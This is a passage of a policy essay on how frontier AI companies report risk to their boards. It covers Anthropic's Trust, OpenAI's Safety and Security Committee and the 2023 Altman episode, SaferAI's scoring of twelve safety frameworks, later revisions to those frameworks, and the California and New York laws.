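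The Trust's main power is still to choose directors. According to the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of them, and the rest are chosen by a vote that the founders control. Two of the seven directors Anthropic lists are executives: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, who chairs the board. A private session between a risk officer and the non-executive directors would therefore have to exclude the board's chair.

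Anthropic's directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the people its conduct affects and its stated public benefit. The prospectus is less clear about who decides on a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on this. Mowshowitz says the Trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported in October that Stubbs had been appointed. This gives the Trust a scientist, but the trustees' main job is to pick directors, so they need good judgement of people at least as much as technical knowledge.

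### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has given its directors more power over releases than Anthropic has, but has published less about what information they receive. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company's commercial business, and the Safety and Security Committee is part of the foundation's board. OpenAI (2025) said in February of that year that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety.

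When OpenAI restructured its business that October, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) put the committee's powers into a signed agreement. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets all of OpenAI's thresholds. A contract between the nonprofit and the business must give the committee an effective right of approval over safety and security. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said the deal is meant to give the committee a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

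On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors are allowed to consider only its mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. A risk report to them should therefore leave out the revenue that a delay would cost, even though that figure might be the most persuasive part of an ordinary company's report.

The committee gets information in several ways. It can review decisions that OpenAI's leadership makes on the advice of the internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI presents material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework* to the committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which oversees systemic risk for European purposes. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the business's board and receives whatever that board regularly receives, plus anything else it gets about safety. But he won't learn of an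 incident this way if managers don't report it to that board.

The committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally asked for a delay. He said its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions, and nobody had pushed back. So at least some reports reach the committee early enough to affect a release, and its members read them closely enough to ask questions. Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know which models these were or what the concerns were. OpenAI also hasn't published its interpretation of "safety and security", which determines what the committee can approve or refuse.

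The directors' double roles could also weaken the committee's reports. Under the terms described in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not sit on the business's board. According to the advocacy page *OpenAI Report Card*, exactly two of the nonprofit's eleven directors meet that condition. The other nine may hear the commercial case for a launch in one meeting and the safety case in another, and have to set aside the first while they consider the second.

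Other developers rely on simpler rules. G42 has committed to reporting every six months, and Amazon has committed to escalating breaches of its thresholds. Each rule would work better combined with the other. If a model crosses a threshold just after a six-monthly report, leaders might not hear about it until the next one. And a company that escalates only breaches may never tell its leaders that several models are just below a threshold.

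### What OpenAI's directors said they didn't know

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. As Stokel-Walker recounts, employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him left.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in a May 2024 podcast that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey later reported two examples in *The Wall Street Journal*. Altman had told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, it covered only one. Microsoft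 had also tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and the independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

OpenAI gave a different account. An executive told staff the day after Altman's dismissal that it had followed a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with safety practices. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, and found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman said he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection. Two members of the new board argued that ChatGPT had been a research project built on an already available model, and said they had found Altman forthcoming.

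If Toner's and Hagey's accounts are right, a risk officer with a separate reporting line to the directors would have helped with some of these problems more than others.

| What the directors lacked | Would a separate line have supplied it? |
|---|---|
| Notice that ChatGPT was about to launch | Only if the report covered new products built on existing models |
| The true number of approved GPT-4 features | Very likely, since the officer would hold the approval records |
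| The unapproved test in India | Likely, if Microsoft had to notify the officer |
| Altman's ownership of the fund | Probably not, since this is a matter for lawyers or auditors |

Even if the new directors are right that ChatGPT seemed minor at the time, the dispute over its launch shows the problem with requiring reports only on new models. ChatGPT added a chat window to an existing model, which made the model useful to millions more people. Such a rule would not have covered the most important launch in OpenAI's history.

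The directors also received some of their information in a poor form. Ilya Sutskever, then a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman and sent it to the independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. Much of the memo's evidence came from one other executive. Regular reports would have let the directors raise and check smaller complaints earlier, perhaps long before anyone considered dismissing the chief executive. The reports would also have left a record to show employees, who got almost no explanation in November 2023.

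A reporting line could not have given the board enough power to enforce its decision. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them, so the directors might have had to back down even with perfect information. The review's finding about trust also limits how much better reports could have helped, because a risk officer can't make up for a board's inability to believe its chief executive.

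### Can part-time directors judge the evidence?

One objection to reporting risk to the board is that most directors can't tell a good safety test from a bad one. Even full-time researchers struggled to interpret some of the evidence in METR's October assessment of Anthropic. A retired executive with half an hour to read the report will not do better, and may approve whatever management proposes.

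Much of a director's job doesn't require technical knowledge. Anyone can ask why a deadline has moved three times, or why the measured risk fell in the same month the test changed. Blue Bell's directors didn't need to understand microbiology to ask for regular reports on listeria.

A board can appoint experts for questions that do require expertise. Kolter is a professor of machine learning. In September 2026 the nonprofit's board added Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had once worked at OpenAI, and he joined the committee. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Someone with these views is unlikely to approve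 a launch without scrutiny, and someone with his expertise can tell when a safety report leaves out the hardest question.

But other directors may defer to one or two experts so completely that those experts effectively make the committee's judgements. Expert directors are also part-time, so Christiano can recognise a weak test but can't rerun it between meetings.

A committee could instead hire its own staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit has anyone dedicated to overseeing the business, although it has hired people to give away money. The nonprofit could afford such staff. Five analysts at $1 million each would cost $5 million a year, or 0.0025% of its stake of close to $200 billion in the business. Under its agreement with the California Attorney General, the business must also give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of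 charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. But analysts on loan from the business would expect to return to it, so the committee would do better to hire at least some from outside.

Outside advice is the remaining option, and the four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* could provide some of it. Mowshowitz and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) both describe the assessors' access as narrower than Altman had promised. It also matters to directors who chooses the questions, because an adviser whom managers hire will mostly answer what managers ask. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to approve reviewers is useful for this reason.

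Directors who can't check a risk estimate themselves could also ask the central risk team and an outside assessor to each estimate the same risk without seeing the other's figure. If one estimate is ten times the other, the directors can refuse to approve the launch until someone explains the difference.

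## What AI companies and lawmakers have committed to

A company can appoint a risk officer and later ignore the officer or abolish the post without telling anyone, so outsiders can hold it only to its public promises and the law. AI developers make most of their public promises in safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI made the most detailed comparison of these frameworks.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

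The researchers scored all twelve companies that had published the frameworks they promised at the 2024 Seoul summit. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu, had promised a framework but not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one. The scores therefore cover the more forthcoming part of the industry.

The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. The criteria give equal weight to that framework's four parts, one of which is governance. A company gets 0% if it doesn't mention a practice, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for a partial account, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% if only minor gaps remain, 90% for a nearly complete account and 100% for a complete one. Firm promises earn more than statements that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored governance first,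 and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. On governance alone, the median was 20%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every governance criterion would have scored 75%.

| | All governance | Executive risk officer | Central risk function | Combining and reporting risk data | People who can challenge management |
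|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 0% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Amazon | 21% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Naver | 18% | 0% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
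| Magic | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 7% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Half of the 48 scores in the last four columns are zero. Companies did best on reporting, probably because they already had to get test results to whoever approves a launch. But this reporting isn't necessarily independent. Amazon's evaluators report a breached threshold to the chief security officer, a lawyer and the head of the model development team, who runs the work that created the risk.

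Some other scores are also weak evidence of independence. Cohere scored 25% for an executive risk officer because its chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist, who presumably also leads research. Nvidia scored 50% for challenge partly because its risk staff interview engineers about capabilities and threats. Interviews are a good way to find problems, but they don't require anyone to change a plan or answer an objection.

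A company's total governance score is a poor guide to whether it separates taking risks from checking them. The four criteria in the table make up only about 13% of the governance score, while risk culture and public transparency make up 15%. xAI scored zero on all four criteria but still scored higher than Google DeepMind and Meta, with almost half of its points coming from culture and transparency. If OpenAI appointed an executive risk officer and earned full marks on that criterion, its governance score would rise by about three points and its overall score by less than one.

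In the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, about four in five experts supported a chief risk officer for companies building artificial general intelligence, and about as many supported a board risk committee. But two years later, only one of twelve company frameworks described an executive risk officer in detail, and two (OpenAI's and Naver's) described a board committee that oversees AI risk. The comparison is a little unfair because some of the twelve companies are not trying to build artificial general intelligence.

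### What the scores leave out

The study covers only published frameworks, so a company can score well for promises it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally publish those results.

Rankings that count more than frameworks give different results. AI Lab Watch, which also looks at a company's research and other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI put Meta ahead, 21% to 20%, mainly because Meta committed more explicitly to modelling threats and monitoring released models.

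The scores also depend on judgement. Another reader might give Nvidia's interviews 10% for challenge instead of 50%. That would lower Nvidia's governance total by only about one point, so a few such disagreements would change the totals little, but the score on any single criterion is less reliable.

G42's second place on governance needs particular caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, and three of the study's researchers co-wrote the paper that supplied the criteria. A company advised by the people who set the criteria can be expected to score well on them. The study discloses SaferAI's work for G42, and the scoring may be fair.

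The 75% figure is probably somewhat too high. The researchers calculated it by taking the best of twelve scores on each criterion, and if some scores are too generous and others too harsh, the best is more likely to be too generous. The figure also combines practices that might not work together. For example, Anthropic's officer approves launches, so a company that copied that post and added a strong challenge role would have to decide whether the officer should challenge decisions or have their own decisions challenged.

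### Old methods or new ones?

The median score is 55 percentage points below the score for the best practices combined on governance, but only 22 points below on risk analysis, where even the best practices are weak. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the governance gap exists mostly because companies have not adopted methods that already exist.

AI developers could plausibly adopt the basic structure of an independent risk function. Banks have had chief risk officers for decades, and a developer doesn't need a scientific breakthrough to appoint one, let the officer meet the directors alone, and write down what happens when the officer objects.

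However, Microsoft and Amazon scored 25% and 21% on governance, well below Anthropic and OpenAI, despite having run big corporate risk and compliance departments for years. Large, long-established companies like these should have an advantage if AI companies only had to copy what other industries do. To explain the gap, the study suggests that frontier AI may need different governance from an ordinary company, that the older companies may not have written their existing practices into their frameworks, or that they may face less pressure to do so because their models are less capable.

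The second reason fits Microsoft well. The company scored highest for naming risk owners and for internal audit, and it earned the audit score by stating that its ordinary corporate auditors also cover its AI framework. Microsoft seems to have borrowed both practices from its existing departments and could probably borrow more.

The argument that AI needs something new is stronger for challenge and for the central risk function. No company scored above 50% on either, so developers have no complete example to copy from each other. They could copy the structure from banks and create the post of risk officer now. But that officer would have no long record of past defaults to check a launch against, so developers will have to keep inventing the officer's methods.

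The study's comparison can't settle the matter, partly because its governance criteria came from other industries, so every practice on the list was one that somebody already knew how to carry out. If AI needs a kind of governance that no bank has tried, it would have received no credit in the study unless it resembled an item on the list.

Companies may also find it easier to make promises when little is at stake. A company that doesn't expect to build a dangerous model, for example, gives up nothing by promising to halt one. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that the study treats as leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta), though those other companies might simply have good ideas.

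### Promises that became vaguer

Two companies revised their frameworks while the researchers were scoring them. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards and that it would notify law enforcement immediately in some cases. In the August version, xAI removed the promise of outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. It also dropped the draft's thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities, which Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded.

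Google DeepMind made a change that matters more for independent risk functions. Its February 2025 framework named three bodies that could review safety decisions: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The September version replaced these names with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". The February version also gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of a speed-up that would call for stronger safeguards. The September version refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", so a risk officer would have to argue that a speed-up was substantial without a figure to cite.

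Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, took effect in April and has a new one-paragraph section on governance. In it, Google DeepMind says it has escalation procedures and has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", but it does not name a specific body or post. The unnamed governance function must find the residual risk acceptable before any release of a model that has reached a danger threshold, and before the riskiest internal uses. It can also give a small group of trusted testers access to a new model without the usual assessment of dangerous capabilities.

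The three councils may well still exist and do the same work, but outsiders can't tell whether they do, or whether the people who approve a launch also run the business that wants it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes the version's earlier warning thresholds and tighter security but calls the governance section thin. The author wants to know who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. Google DeepMind could answer both questions in a few sentences without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

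In its first framework, OpenAI committed to a team effort to find new kinds of risk and warned that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete. Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the version they scored. A central risk team would normally do this work, so OpenAI gave up part of a function that it had never had in full.

A company may make a promise vaguer as an honest correction, for example after learning that a test was badly designed or that a committee duplicated another's work. The study criticizes xAI and Google DeepMind for changing their wording without explaining why.

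### What would score differently now

The study first appeared in December 2025. A later revision mentions but does not score Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite. Several scores would probably change today. The new figures below are rough estimates on the study's scale.

| Company and criterion | Study's score | Probable score now | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, executive risk officer | 75% | 75% | The post still has detailed duties, though it has lost some powers |
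| Anthropic, challenge | 25% | 50% | Internal criticism of every Risk Report is now a firm promise |
| Anthropic, letting outside reviewers publish freely | 0% | 50% or more | Reviewers may publish anything that is not confidential |
| Anthropic, pausing when safeguards fall short | 50% | 25% | The promise now depends on what competitors do |
| Google DeepMind, escalation procedures | 0% | 10% | The framework mentions them without describing them |
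| Naver, central risk function | 25% | 50% | It has a new safety centre with its own staff |
| OpenAI, executive risk officer | 0% | 0% | Its newer framework names no such post |

Anthropic's promise to outside reviewers is the clearest improvement. All twelve companies in the study had scored zero on letting outsiders write up their findings without interference. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic will bar reviewers of its Risk Reports from disclosing confidential information but will not otherwise restrict what they publish, including criticism of the company's conduct. OpenAI has also given its embedded assessors some protection against having unwelcome findings cut, but this would earn no credit under the study's scoring because the terms are in a separate announcement.

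Anthropic used to promise to stop whenever its safeguards fell short. It now promises to delay as long as necessary only if it has a clear lead in building highly capable models, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such models can make a strong case that those models are safe. In the most likely situation, a close race in which some rivals are careless, the policy permits a delay but does not require one. A risk officer who wanted to stop a launch would therefore have a weaker rule to cite than under the old version.

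Anthropic has also dropped its promise to tell the American government when a model needs more than the basic level of protection. That promise helped it score 90% for sharing information, so the score would probably be lower now. Until July, Anthropic had to show the full text of each Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance, but now it only has to show it to at least 200 employees. It narrowed access because some facts are important to the risk but too sensitive to share widely as the company grows. This is sensible, but it leaves fewer people able to notice a mistake. Anthropic does publish a reason for most of its changes, and the study gives it credit for that.

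OpenAI's arrangements are the least settled. In May 2026, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to meet new laws in California and Europe, while keeping its older *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach. The new document assigns legal responsibility to two OpenAI companies, one American and one Irish. It also lists who may propose changes to it: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and other top executives. None of these is a company-wide executive risk officer, though the chief compliance officer's role might be a natural starting point for creating one.

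Two of the posts on that list were in doubt within three months, because the head of safety had left and because of the disputed report, covered by Constantin, that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team. A framework is more useful if it names posts, but readers still have to check whether anyone holds them.

OpenAI has also started to revise the older framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the rewrite followed signs that a model called Astra was close to the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of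 the most advanced training runs. This would bring scrutiny earlier, when changing course is still fairly easy. The proposal would do much more for independence if OpenAI also required someone outside the training team to approve the documents.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which should make unexplained rewrites like those of 2025 harder.

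SB 53 requires the framework to describe the internal governance practices that make sure the company carries out its own processes, but the company chooses those practices. The law does not require a risk officer, a central risk team or any separation between the people who build a model and the people who judge its risk. A developer could give all the governance work to its head of research, describe this accurately and comply.

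SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which would include most of a central risk team. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities, or to someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share its reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. This lets worried staff reach the board in a way the chief executive can't legally block. But the channel is for serious allegations, so a reviewer who thinks a test was too easy would probably not use it, and the law gives that reviewer no right to an answer.

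A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that had promised a review by a named council would break its framework if it skipped the review, but one that had promised a review by an "appropriate governance function" could argue that almost any meeting was enough.

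Companies can also limit which of their commitments the law covers by keeping a voluntary policy separate from their legal compliance framework. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a compliance framework, which the SaferAI researchers considered less comprehensive. A company might face no fine for breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy. The GovAI commentary on Google DeepMind argues that such a split is unnecessary and tentatively praises the company for keeping one framework.

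New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have required large developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including that law's reliance on published frameworks. The amended act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

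When a company names a senior person, the public knows who should answer for a failure, but that doesn't make the person independent. The original bill would also have let a company name its head of research. Neither state requires the person who oversees risk to be free of responsibility for the product, to report to the board or to have more protection from dismissal than other staff. The European code goes further on separating oversight from the product, because it separates monitoring from running the business.

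California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to name responsible senior staff and hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, relies mainly on disclosure, so it works only if the frameworks that developers publish are specific enough for outsiders to check.

Stelling and colleagues think AI companies' current frameworks are better suited to helping a company learn than to holding it to account. Developers can fairly argue for some flexibility, since a test that is useful in January may be obsolete by June. That argument applies much less to governance. A company could change its tests every month and still tell the public who reviews a launch, whom that person reports to and what happens if the head of product disagrees.
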